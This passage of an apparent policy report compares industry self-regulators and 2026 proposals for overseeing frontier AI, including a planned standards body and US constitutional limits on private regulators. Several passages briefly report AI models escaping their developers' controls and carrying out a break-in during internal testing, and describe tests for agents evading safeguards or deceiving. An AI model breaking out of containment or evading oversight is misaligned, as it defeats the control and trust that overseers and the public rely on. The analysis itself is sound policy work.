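In 2002 the association's representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*) that it had replaced the old codes with a modernized management system and added a mandatory security program with outside verification. King, citing a federal government report, later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that his research with Lenox had directly helped the program improve. The change came more than a decade after the program began, and followed a study that depended on emissions data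 the government had forced companies to publish.

### Financial crises and the case for an AI version

Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, sees finance as a warning to anyone designing a FINRA for AI. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), he accepts that AI needs more regulation and that a self-regulatory organization could do a limited part of the job, but argues that public oversight must take the lead. He also argues that policymakers must avoid locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

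From 2004, the five largest independent American investment banks could volunteer for SEC supervision of their whole business. By the end of September 2008, one had gone bankrupt, two had sold themselves to avoid failure, and the other two had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, then closed the program and said that "voluntary regulation does not work". FINRA regulated brokers, but it had no mandate to judge whether a bank's mortgage investments could bring down the financial system. An AI body that tested models for dangerous abilities could have a similar gap in its authority, since it might have no power over how a bank or an army used them.

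The crisis also exposed a conflict of interest at credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies whose securities they rated and had given top ratings to many mortgage investments that later collapsed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* calls this the closest comparison to AI companies paying for their own evaluators. It recommends that AI companies not fund the writing of standards, though they could pay for shared testing equipment.

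Supporters of a supervised body generally want the government involved. Lawfare argues that a supervised self-regulatory organization can write binding rules, but only subject to government approval and modification. The Frontier Model Forum already coordinates risk management among most leading developers, but it lacks FINRA's legal authority, compulsory membership and public oversight. The supporters and Steele are fairly close on the need for government involvement, and differ mainly over how much the private body should do.

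*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* makes two practical arguments for giving industry a large role. The first is that an industry-funded body would be free of government salary limits. The second answers the fear that companies would capture the body. Companies already influence AI policy through opaque lobbying, and a formal process would at least give the government and outsiders a defined role. This is reasonable, but a formal process did not stop Nasdaq dealers from influencing NASD.

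The other argument, made in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), is that frontier AI moves too fast for ordinary federal rulemaking, although the same newspaper had published a case for abolishing self-regulatory organizations a year earlier. FINRA's trust fund exemption took about ten months, which suggests that private drafting saves little time when a public agency has to approve an ordinary rule. An AI body would gain speed mostly by using something like FINRA's immediate-effect filings, so each rule would get less scrutiny before it applied.

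### What the successful bodies share

Companies cannot easily leave any of the three bodies with better records. A broker would lose its business, a grid operator would remain subject to NERC's standards, and a nuclear company would have trouble with its insurer. A public agency that can impose heavier penalties also backs each body. The bodies' inspectors know the industry and can see what happens inside a company. Responsible Care had plenty of expertise and thousands of meetings, but no outside checks and no serious penalty. King similarly concluded that effective programs share outside pressure, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum for revising the rules.

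These conditions are not sufficient. NASD in the early 1990s had compulsory members, expert staff and a federal supervisor, and the dealers still got their way. Outsiders need not control the board, though, since INPO has always belonged to the utilities. The difference may be that every Nasdaq dealer profited from wide spreads, while every nuclear company stood to lose from an accident at someone else's plant. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) makes the related point that one firm's failure often harms the whole industry.

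AI companies each have a reason to want their rivals to be careful, because a disaster caused by one developer would probably bring strict regulation for all of them. But they would all save money if the standard were easy to meet. They also compete for the same customers and staff, whereas nuclear utilities in the 1980s were mostly regional monopolies that could share what they knew without losing customers. This makes the nuclear model harder to copy than its supporters tend to suggest, and independent control over the standards more important.

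Four cases can support only modest conclusions. The Responsible Care study is the only one here that compared members with similar non-members over time. No such comparison is possible for FINRA because almost every broker must join, and the gains in electricity and nuclear power coincided with other changes. All four bodies are well known and long-lived, so the sample excludes private regulators that collapsed early. It also omits bodies that might fit the pattern less well, such as the audit regulator PCAOB. Together, NERC's history and the Responsible Care study are fairly strong evidence that penalties and outside checks matter. The evidence on how many board seats the industry should have is much weaker.

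Regulators in all of these industries could also measure what they were regulating. Engineers can count power failures and emergency shutdowns, and economists can check emissions and quotes. As the Council on Foreign Relations article points out, there is no settled science of assessing frontier models, and a certificate may not describe a system that has changed since it was issued. An inspector with FINRA's powers could inspect every laboratory and still not know whether a model was safe to release.

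## Proposals for a joint standards body for frontier AI

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Hassabis published on 14 July 2026, is the best-known plan for a joint body. It proposes that the United States set up a body modeled on FINRA. Because nobody has a settled way to certify a frontier model, testing would be voluntary at first and compulsory later. Amodei and OpenAI had published their own plans in June. All three plans would have outsiders test the most capable models, and they differ mainly over who could stop a release. Compulsory approval was proposed earlier, in May 2023, when Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most powerful models and be able to revoke those licenses.

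### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis wants a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who release their models for anyone to download and adapt. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he went further and described a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. The essay does not say who would choose the members. A prominent computer scientist may own shares in a laboratory or consult for one, so conflict-of-interest rules would matter at least as much as the number of seats.

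Most of the money would come from industry, but Hassabis doesn't specify whether companies would pay a compulsory levy or contribute voluntarily. If contributions were voluntary, a company unhappy with its test results could cut its funding for the tester.

A model would count as "Frontier-class" if it scored above certain thresholds on a set of benchmarks (standard tests of ability) that the body would choose and keep updating. A computation threshold like the one in SB 53 can miss a small model that is unusually good at hacking and catch a large one that is not. Benchmarks, however, have to be run before anyone knows whether the rules apply, at first presumably by the developer. Hassabis hopes developers will want the label, and told Axios that being tested would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset". That is plausible while the tests are voluntary, but less so once the label brings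 the risk of a ban.

The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and other high-risk abilities. For agents, testers would look for attempts to get around safeguards and for signs of deception. They would also check for some good practices, such as whether a model reasons in text that people can read. At first, the body would revise the tests about every quarter and write them in consultation with the AI laboratories. Later it would build its own secret tests, because a company that knows the questions can train its model on the answers. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help in areas that involve national security.

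In the voluntary phase, developers would share each model up to 30 days before release, the same period as in Trump's June order. Hassabis writes that once the testing had proved "effective and robust", formalization "could quickly follow", and frontier models would then have to pass the tests before deployment in the US market. The proposal depends largely on this change, but he does not explain who would decide that the tests were good enough, or on what evidence. Companies that expected to fail would have a reason to keep finding fault with the tests. Congress would probably have to act too, since a private body cannot bar models from the market by itself.

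A company that refused to take part in the voluntary phase would lose only some prestige, but in the compulsory phase it would lose its American customers. This threat would work well against a company that sells access to its model but poorly against a foreign developer that posted its model online, because Americans could still download the file even if American companies could not legally host it. Hassabis's own forecast makes this weakness serious, since he told Axios that dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities could exist inside open-source models within 18 months, beyond any government's control.

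The essay also proposes that the body could coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs" if the situation became serious enough. A joint slowdown would answer Kaplan's argument that one company achieves little by pausing alone. But the plan's only sanction is exclusion from the US market, which wouldn't stop a company from training a model it doesn't sell. Hassabis doesn't define a slowdown or say who would order one. An agreement among competitors to slow development would also raise questions under competition law.

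Testing before release has another gap, because models can cause harm earlier, during a developer's internal tests. Two days after the essay appeared, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in that OpenAI's models had carried out during an internal test. An examiner who received those models 30 days before release would have been too late to prevent it.

### Amodei's federal agency

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Anthropic had previously supported only transparency laws because it was unclear in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take. Rules written too early, he argues, might have missed the real risks while adding pointless paperwork. He now thinks the risks have arrived, and compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft design before the plane can carry passengers, and Amodei wants a government that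 can likewise block or reverse the release of a model that fails high safety standards.

His plan would give the power to a public agency instead of a board. Testing would cover biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up any of the other three. The testers could be civil servants or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects.

The Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) published with the essay, would cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of California's figure, and whose revenue or research spending exceeds the limits that Baker Botts described. Within six months of the law's enactment, each of these developers would have to engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the developer's latest risk report unredacted, have access to its most capable models,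 and publish a review saying whether it disagreed with the developer about the level of risk. The developer generally could not restrict what the evaluator published, except to protect confidential information.

Anthropic also addresses the risk, which Hassabis mostly leaves alone, that a company may shop around for the most lenient evaluator. The agency could rate evaluators for the rigor of their published reasoning and assign the best ones at random, at least in high-stakes cases. The government or a common industry fund could pay the evaluators, so that none depended on the company it was judging. FINRA's examiners have a similar protection, because a brokerage firm cannot choose who inspects it.

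The framework is more cautious than the essay about blocking a model. Anthropic offers policymakers a list of options, not a single proposal. In one of them, the agency could act on any of four violations:

- The developer had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had an interest in the result.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
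- The evaluator or the developer's own assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe from a model as deployed, even with its safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. One suggested safeguard would forbid it to act on its own opinion of the risk, so it could not act against a model that a qualified evaluator with proper access had cleared, even if its staff thought the model was dangerous.

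The framework differs somewhat from aviation regulation because it ties the outside review to a risk report that developers publish at least every six months, so a company could release a new model between reviews. The draft bill that Anthropic later shared with Congress is narrower still, since the government could halt a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent and a federal judge agreed. Airlines, by contrast, cannot fly an uncertified plane even if no one has shown that a crash is imminent. Axios summarized Amodei's position as a power to block releases from the first day, which fits the essay much better than the documents that followed it.

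A company that skipped its evaluation would face civil penalties that rose with its worldwide revenue and with repeated violations, though the framework gives no percentages. Unlike SB 53's fixed maximum, such penalties could still matter to the largest developers. State laws would stay in force unless Congress passed something at least as strong, and complying with the federal rules would not protect a company from lawsuits under state law.

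### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) would build on CAISI's existing testing. Congress would make CAISI permanent, fund it, give it freer hiring rules and provide secure computers for classified work. Its director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet official. Once CAISI had enough expertise and staff, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release.

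CAISI would assess what the model could do and how well its safeguards worked, and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block anything. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and explain its response. The Institute for Security and Technology's commentary, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, treats the lack of a veto as the central question and contrasts it with Anthropic's plan, under which the government could block or reverse a release.

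OpenAI argues that CAISI first has to earn credibility, and that it should take on new duties only as its staff and funding grow. That is a reasonable concern about an agency with a $10 million budget. But the blueprint makes a second concession, which would let a developer release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked people or hardware. Some time limit is sensible, because an agency without one could block a model by never finishing its work. But this one would let Congress cancel the requirement in practice by underfunding CAISI, without voting to repeal it.

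OpenAI's plan addresses what happens inside a laboratory better than Hassabis's does. CAISI-certified organizations would periodically assess companies above a certain level of capability, examining the models they use internally, their monitoring, and their progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Large developers would also hire an outside auditor every year to check that they were following their own safety frameworks.

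The blueprint calls for "enforceable consequences" for companies that break these duties, but doesn't name any. It would limit federal business with companies that refuse evaluation, since agencies could not use an unevaluated frontier model on government systems or buy products that relied on one for sensitive work.

Altman has separately proposed an international forum. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that he and other executives discussed the idea with heads of government on 17 June. He set it out in the *Financial Times* two weeks later. The forum would bring together government representatives and independent experts, establish standards, and make AI technology "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI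 standards* (2026) quotes him. The penalty would be loss of access, which could harm a country that depends on American models but would have little effect on a rival developer that has its own. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended that the governments accept the companies' offer on condition that public officials and civil society groups also helped write the standards.

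On 9 September, after the summer's break-ins, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". This was only partly the reversal that NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* described, because the June blueprint had already asked for mandatory evaluations. OpenAI's position on state laws changed more clearly. In June it had wanted a federal law that would override state laws on the same risks, but it now promised to support state bills until Congress acted. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reported that OpenAI endorsed four California bills, including some it had earlier declined to back.

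The September statement did not endorse a particular federal bill (Diario TI, *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada*, 2026). OpenAI proposed that laboratories also agree on voluntary standards for monitoring models and reporting serious incidents, but it said these should complement government oversight, not replace it. By the end of the month, the three companies were planning a body with no government oversight.

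### One failed test under the three plans

| | Hassabis | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who governs | A board that includes independent experts and open-source representatives | A federal agency | CAISI |
| Who pays for testing | Mostly industry | Government or a shared industry fund | Mostly Congress |
| Which models | Those above benchmark thresholds, from any country | Those of developers above computing and spending or revenue thresholds | The "most capable", with thresholds still to come |
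| Submission | Voluntary, then compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory once CAISI is ready |
| Who can stop a release | At first nobody; later, failing the test closes the US market | An agency or a court, after listed violations | Nobody |
| Cost of refusing | Prestige at first; later, the US market | Fines that rise with revenue, and possibly a ban on further releases | Unspecified penalties and the loss of some federal business |

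Suppose testers find, ten days before a launch, that a model gives working instructions for making a dangerous pathogen despite its safeguards. In Hassabis's voluntary phase, the company could launch anyway, and the public might never learn of the finding because his essay doesn't require the body to publish it. Under OpenAI's plan, the company could also launch, but it would have to publish the finding and defend its decision. Few companies would want to do that, so disclosure might stop most such launches. It would be least effective against a company that cared little about its reputation.

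Under Anthropic's framework, the agency could act against the company, though perhaps only after the release. Of these arrangements, only Hassabis's compulsory phase would make the launch illegal. If that phase ever began, his plan, modelled on a brokers' association, would therefore be stricter at the moment of release than Anthropic's, which is modelled on the aviation regulator.

### How the government version stalled

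Hassabis had briefed the Trump administration, other laboratory heads and European officials before he published his essay. He told Axios that "the noises I've been hearing are very positive", and hoped the body would be working before the end of the year. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella publicly praised the plan. Officials had reason to be interested because they had improvised restrictions on two companies' models within a month and had no procedure for doing it again.

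The White House considered a regulator run jointly with industry and drafted an executive order. According to 李, who relays The Information's reporting, the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Stan attributes the failure to too little support inside the administration. Both accounts may be right, since officials who already doubted the plan would have found it easier to drop once two powerful executives opposed it. Nvidia sells chips to developers of every size, so it could lose sales under rules that slowed training or discouraged smaller laboratories.

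The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government got more involved. Congress was moving slowly ahead of the November elections, and the administration was not pressing for new rules of its own. This suited officials who wanted to postpone a decision. The three companies already broadly agreed with one another, so they could satisfy the request without persuading Meta or Nvidia, whose opposition had stopped the order.

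Zuckerberg and Huang did sign the White House Accord, which committed them to much less than the draft order presumably would have. The result was two overlapping efforts. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body among themselves and had also promised to meet regularly with Meta, Nvidia and xAI to establish standards under the Accord.

### The plan for SAFA

By mid-September the three companies were considering a self-regulatory body, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information reported the plan for SAFA on 24 September, and 李 lists four tasks for it:

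- support third-party testing of models before deployment
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- work out what the laboratories must do to keep the voluntary promises they have already made
- set qualifications for independent auditors

The third task could be the most useful, given how vague Wang and her colleagues found the promises of 2023. If SAFA turned a promise such as "robust" controls into a list of things an auditor could check, the FTC and the courts could compare a company's conduct with that list. The work would also be fairly quick, since the companies have already made the promises.

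By late September, the working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself or how it would divide testing with CAISI. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources to keep up with increasingly complex models, and wanted to add to the tests it already runs. Others might reasonably worry about duplication, because a developer tested by both bodies could give more publicity to the more favorable result. CAISI also has access to classified knowledge about weapons, which a private body would find hard to replace. A sensible division would leave tests that need this knowledge to the government and give SAFA the expensive, unclassified work.

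Membership was also an open question. SAFA would set the benchmarks that decide which models need evaluation, as in Hassabis's plan. The planners did not expect Meta or most open-source developers to be in the first round, though their models might qualify later. Some people in the industry feared that the standards would become a barrier to competitors who had no part in writing them. That fear has some basis, since a company's model could exceed a threshold that three of its rivals had chosen, although without a law the company could ignore the result.

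The planners' list of possible leaders drew on both parties and included Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the Trump White House on AI; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser; Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. ETV Bharat reported that the companies had already approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Officials who know both administrations would be useful to a body that hopes for government backing later.

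The field is small, and two of the possible scientific advisers already have ties to OpenAI. Beth Barnes founded METR, which examined the Hugging Face break-in for OpenAI. Paul Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and advises CAISI. If he also joined SAFA, he would help govern a developer while advising both the government's tester and the industry's standards body. Few people understand these models as well as he does, and excluding everyone with such ties would leave very few candidates. SAFA would still need a public rule about when an adviser must step aside. According to 李, the companies had not yet contacted everyone on the list of possible advisers, and it was unclear whether all of them were still under consideration.

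SAFA had apparently not opened by early December 2026. The Information's sources had hoped for a launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, and neither the companies nor SAFA seems to have announced one since.

### What the Frontier Model Forum already does

The three companies and Microsoft invited other developers to join when they launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023) lists safety research, standards, independent evaluations and best practices among the forum's first goals. The forum is now a nonprofit that identifies best practices, supports the development of standards, advances research, and helps companies and governments share information.

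The Forum's stated goals overlap heavily with SAFA's, but SAFA's output would be more precise, and qualified auditors would check compliance. Consider a rule that tests of hacking ability must run in an environment with no route to the internet. The Forum can collect its members' experience and publish advice on sealing a test environment. SAFA could write the rule as a requirement, specify the evidence a company must keep, and qualify an auditor to inspect it.

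By September 2026, three of the Forum's four founders had confirmed that models had escaped their controls. This is a good reason to doubt that sharing advice is enough, though the Forum may still have been useful, since nobody knows how many other mistakes its members avoided by sharing what they knew. One person who had worked with the Forum was skeptical of SAFA too, remarking that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new institution.

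### Who should pay for the standards

In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy advised letting AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing standards. Hassabis's plan conflicts with this advice because industry would provide most of the proposed body's budget for both. Anthropic's common fund is closer to the advice, since companies would pay for evaluators and a public agency could publish the standards that evaluators must meet.

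SAFA's plans almost exactly reverse the division in the Council on Foreign Relations article, which would let companies pay for the costly work of testing. SAFA's firmest plans are to write reporting rules and set qualifications for auditors, presumably with money from the three companies. Its planners had not decided to take on testing.

Supporters of industry funding usually argue that governments can't afford the people and computers. This argument is strong for testing and much weaker for standards, because drafting a standard takes experts but very little computing power, and a public budget could probably cover it. The experts would still have to come largely from the laboratories, just as electricity standards rely on specialists from the industry.

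### SAFA and FINRA compared

Stan notes that SAFA's planners modeled it on FINRA. The six governing tasks show how much of FINRA's design they had copied by late September.

| Task | FINRA | SAFA as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Writing standards | Staff draft them and committees comment | Rules for incident reports, auditors and existing promises |
| Approving them | FINRA's board, then the SEC | No government approval |
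| Monitoring compliance | Regular examinations, with power to demand records | Qualified auditors, and possibly SAFA's own tests |
| Judging breaches | A hearing panel | No known procedure |
| Punishing them | Fines, suspension or expulsion | No known penalties |
| Hearing appeals | An internal council, the SEC, then a federal court | No known procedure |

The blanks at the bottom of SAFA's column are there partly because the plan was new, and the companies may fill them in. They could sign a membership contract that provided for fines and an arbitrator. Keeping members would be harder. A broker that leaves FINRA loses its business, whereas a developer that left SAFA could go on selling its models the next day. The members would know this when they set the size of the fines.

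Approval is harder to add than penalties, because a membership contract can create penalties but not an agency like the SEC that can reject a weak standard or require one where none exists. Such an agency would also make the Council on Foreign Relations' concern about funding less pressing, because companies could pay for the drafting without making the final decision.

SAFA's qualifications for auditors might gain some force from state law. California's AB 1405 calls for a state register of AI auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers, according to Diario TI. Auditors approved by SAFA would still have to register under conditions set by California. But state officials will need criteria, and they would be tempted to borrow a detailed set from the three leading laboratories. The borrowed criteria would become binding, though SAFA itself would gain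 no power. California would then have to guard against weak criteria, as the SEC is supposed to do with FINRA's.

As planned, SAFA looks more like NERC, the electricity standards body, before 2005 than like FINRA. NERC's rules were voluntary then, but when Congress made reliability standards mandatory, the industry already had experienced people and written rules to start from.

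## Constitutional limits on a private AI regulator in the United States

If Congress gave SAFA's rules legal force, as it did for NERC's in 2005, a developer that disliked them would probably sue, using an argument from the New Deal known as the private nondelegation doctrine. The doctrine restricts the handing over of public power to private parties. The argument is that writing or enforcing rules for people who have not agreed to them is a government power that must stay with the government, so a private body may do this work only under a public agency that can overrule it. Judges now largely agree on what the doctrine requires when a private body writes rules, but they disagree about what it requires when a private body enforces them.

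### Whether government power must stay with government

In 1935 Congress tried to stabilize the coal industry by letting coal companies regulate one another. Producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal could agree on maximum working hours with the representatives of most miners, and the limit then applied to every company in the scheme. A heavy tax on companies that stayed out made joining close to compulsory. The Supreme Court struck down the scheme in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), calling it "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" (Congressional Research Service, *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine*, 2026). The Court objected that large producers could set the terms on which their smaller competitors did business. A law that let Google, OpenAI and Anthropic write compulsory rules for Meta would have the same flaw.

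The limits on private regulators have two constitutional sources, which call for different remedies. Under the separation of powers, the problem is that the wrong people hold the power, so supervision by an agency can cure it. Under the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, the problem is self-interest. In 2016 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, struck down a law that gave Amtrak, the passenger railroad, a say in performance standards that affected freight railroads. The Supreme Court had already held that Amtrak was part of the government for this purpose, but the appeals court still objected to a railroad regulating its competitors. An AI body therefore needs both agency supervision and a board that its largest members don't control.

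Some lawyers doubt that the private nondelegation doctrine exists. The law professor Alexander Volokh calls it a myth in an article he cites on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson expressed skepticism about it in 2025. The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal law on this ground since 1936. Volokh still thinks the Constitution limits private regulators, but he argues that challengers should rely on other clauses. Most judges still apply the doctrine, so anyone drafting an AI law has to assume that it exists.

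### Which powers belong to government

Making compulsory rules is easy to classify as an exercise of government power. Enforcement is harder to classify because private bodies often punish people. For example, a chess federation can ban a player for cheating, and no one considers that an exercise of government power.

The main dispute concerns the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020, in which Congress recognized a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety. Five of its nine directors come from outside the industry. Owners, trainers and jockeys must register with the Authority, which can investigate, fine and sue them. The FTC oversees the Authority. Congress modeled the system on the SEC's supervision of bodies such as FINRA, according to the government's filing in one of the cases (Sauer, Shumate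 et al., 2026, *Brief for the Federal Respondents*).

In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down the Authority's enforcement powers (Fifth Circuit, 2026). The law had put a private corporation in charge of investigating, searching, punishing and suing, which the court regarded as "quintessentially executive functions".

Two months earlier another appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, had ruled in favor of the US Center for SafeSport, a private body that handles abuse complaints in Olympic sports. *4th Circ. Rejects Equestrians' Bid To Revive SafeSport Suit* (Steele, 2026) describes the ruling as allowing SafeSport, as a private entity, to enforce its rules and punish participants. The two results are hard to reconcile, since a rider who wants to compete at the Olympics has little more choice than a jockey about following a private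 body's rules. One possible distinction is that sports federations policed their own events long before Congress got involved, whereas federal law makes the horseracing rules compulsory for the whole industry.

An AI safety regulator would look more like the horseracing body. Its fines and suspensions would rest on contract if joining were optional, but they would be hard to describe as private if developers needed its approval to sell models.

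### What counts as being able to overrule

After *Carter Coal*, Congress rewrote the coal law so that regional boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Supreme Court upheld this in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards "function[ed] subordinately" to the commission. The coal companies on the boards still had an interest in high prices, but they no longer made the final decision.

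The Court applied the same reasoning in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telephone companies to subsidize service for poor and rural customers, and a private nonprofit estimates the program's costs and the companies' revenues. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the nonprofit's figures. By six votes to three, the Court upheld the arrangement because the private recommendations "cannot go into effect without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given".

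This makes the doctrine easy to satisfy when a private body writes rules. The agency needs the power to refuse them, but a court will not ask how often it uses that power. A Commerce Department unit could therefore approve every SAFA standard unread, and the arrangement would be useless but still constitutional. Only Congress can prevent that, by giving the agency enough staff to review the standards.

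The horseracing law originally did not meet even this modest requirement. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit found that the FTC could check whether the Authority's rules were consistent with the Act but could not overrule the Authority on policy, whereas the SEC could "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of the bodies it supervises. Within weeks, Congress gave the FTC nearly the same powers. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted that this had cured the rulemaking defect, according to 600 Camp's *Off to the Races* (2024), and Sauer and colleagues say that no appeals court now disagrees.

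The Fifth Circuit struck down the Authority's enforcement powers in 2024, and the Supreme Court paused the ruling that October, as Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket* describes. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told the Fifth and Sixth Circuits to reconsider their horseracing decisions in light of *Consumers' Research*. The two courts then reached opposite conclusions on whether the Authority's enforcement powers are constitutional.

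In *State of Oklahoma v. United States*, the Sixth Circuit upheld the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act, which lets a private Authority regulate racing under the FTC's oversight. The court reasoned that the FTC could review every penalty from scratch and could write rules restricting the Authority's investigations, including a rule requiring it to get permission before bringing a case. The Fifth Circuit later held that this control came too late. The Act did not require the Authority to get the FTC's approval before investigating or charging anyone. Penalties took effect at once unless the FTC or its administrative judge paused them, and a trainer facing an expensive case might settle before the FTC reviewed it.

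Sauer and colleagues defend the Act with an example. If the Authority watches a video of a race and finds that a jockey used the riding crop too often, the FTC can watch the same video and decide for itself, so in practice the Authority has only made a recommendation. This argument is persuasive for riding crops but less so for frontier models. If an AI body found a developer's safeguards inadequate after weeks of expensive testing, an agency without the computers or staff to repeat the tests would have to take much of the finding on trust, and its review would not be independent in practice.

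The Sixth Circuit also faced an easier question than an AI body eventually would. The states challenged the Act "on its face", so they had to show that it was invalid in every possible application. The court left open whether a particular punishment might go too far.

In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), FINRA had ordered Alpine, a small brokerage firm, to stop certain practices, and then began a fast-track case to expel it for disobeying. Expulsion would have closed the firm before the SEC could review the decision. The D.C. Circuit held that Alpine was likely to win on private nondelegation grounds, and barred FINRA from expelling it until the SEC had reviewed the case or the time to ask for review had run out. The court let FINRA's case continue in the meantime. This dispute led to FINRA's 2025 rule delaying some expulsions.

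*Alpine* matters for AI because a short suspension can do permanent damage. If a private body blocked a model for three months during an appeal, competitors might overtake it before the developer won. A court that followed *Alpine* could reasonably treat such a suspension like an expulsion.

Review can also be very slow. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026) describes the case of Frank Black, whose North Carolina firm spent about ten years in proceedings before FINRA and the SEC over sanctions of more than $70,000. The group campaigns against agency power, so its account is one-sided, but the case challenges FINRA's whole disciplinary system in the Fourth Circuit, the court that ruled for SafeSport.

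Parties on both sides of the horseracing dispute asked the Supreme Court to intervene. The government urged it to take the Fifth Circuit's case, and the petitions were pending in September 2026. A decision on the merits is unlikely before 2027. The Act remains in force in most of the country, though Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update* notes that an injunction blocks its enforcement in Louisiana.

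### The right to a jury

Even a well-supervised regulator may be unable to impose fines by itself. The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in many civil cases. The SEC used its own administrative process to fine a hedge fund manager and his firm $300,000 for fraud. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that they were entitled to a jury trial in federal court, because the fine was meant to punish and the charge closely resembled an ordinary fraud suit.

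*Jarkesy* did not forbid all agency fines. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Court allowed an agency to fine employers for unsafe workplaces without a jury, reasoning that Congress had created new "public rights" that ordinary courts had never handled. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA to SCOTUS* (2026) asks the justices to overrule that decision in *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards*, a case about penalties against a farm. An appeals court had held the Labor Department's in-house proceedings unconstitutional, according to *Short Circuit* (2026), published by the Institute for Justice, whose lawyers represent the farm. The Supreme Court scheduled the argument for 10 November 2026 and should rule by the summer of 2027.

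Under current law, whether an AI regulator's fine requires a jury trial would probably depend on the rule. A fine for releasing a model before a 30-day test ends looks like the one in *Atlas Roofing*, which did not require a jury, since no such duty existed before the statute. A fine for misleading customers about safety looks like the fraud penalty in *Jarkesy*, which did. A fine for careless safeguards falls between the two because it resembles a negligence suit. If the farm wins a broad ruling, all of these fines might require a jury.

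It is less clear how this applies to private discipline. The Seventh Amendment limits the government, and FINRA says it is not a government actor. The New Civil Liberties Alliance objects that FINRA cannot avoid the jury requirement by claiming to be private while using unsupervised government power. For an AI body, closer agency control over its cases would reduce the risk of a private nondelegation challenge but make it easier to argue that its fines are the government's.

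### Appointing and removing the regulators

The Constitution also controls who may hold government power. An official who exercises significant federal authority in a continuing position is an "officer". The president must appoint the most senior officers with the Senate's consent, while Congress can let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint the rest.

*Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) shows how these rules apply to a body that Congress described as private. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board after the Enron scandal to inspect and punish auditors. The SEC appointed the board's five members but could dismiss them only for good cause. The Court assumed that the president could likewise dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause. The parties agreed that the board was part of the government for constitutional purposes. The Court held that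 the two layers of protection left the president with too little control. It removed the board members' protection, and the board continued to operate.

Later cases have mostly increased presidential control. *Lucia v. SEC* (2018) held that the SEC's in-house judges were officers who needed a proper appointment. *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) required that a Senate-confirmed official be able to review patent judges' decisions. In 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of several independent agencies, including the FTC, while lawsuits over the dismissals continued.

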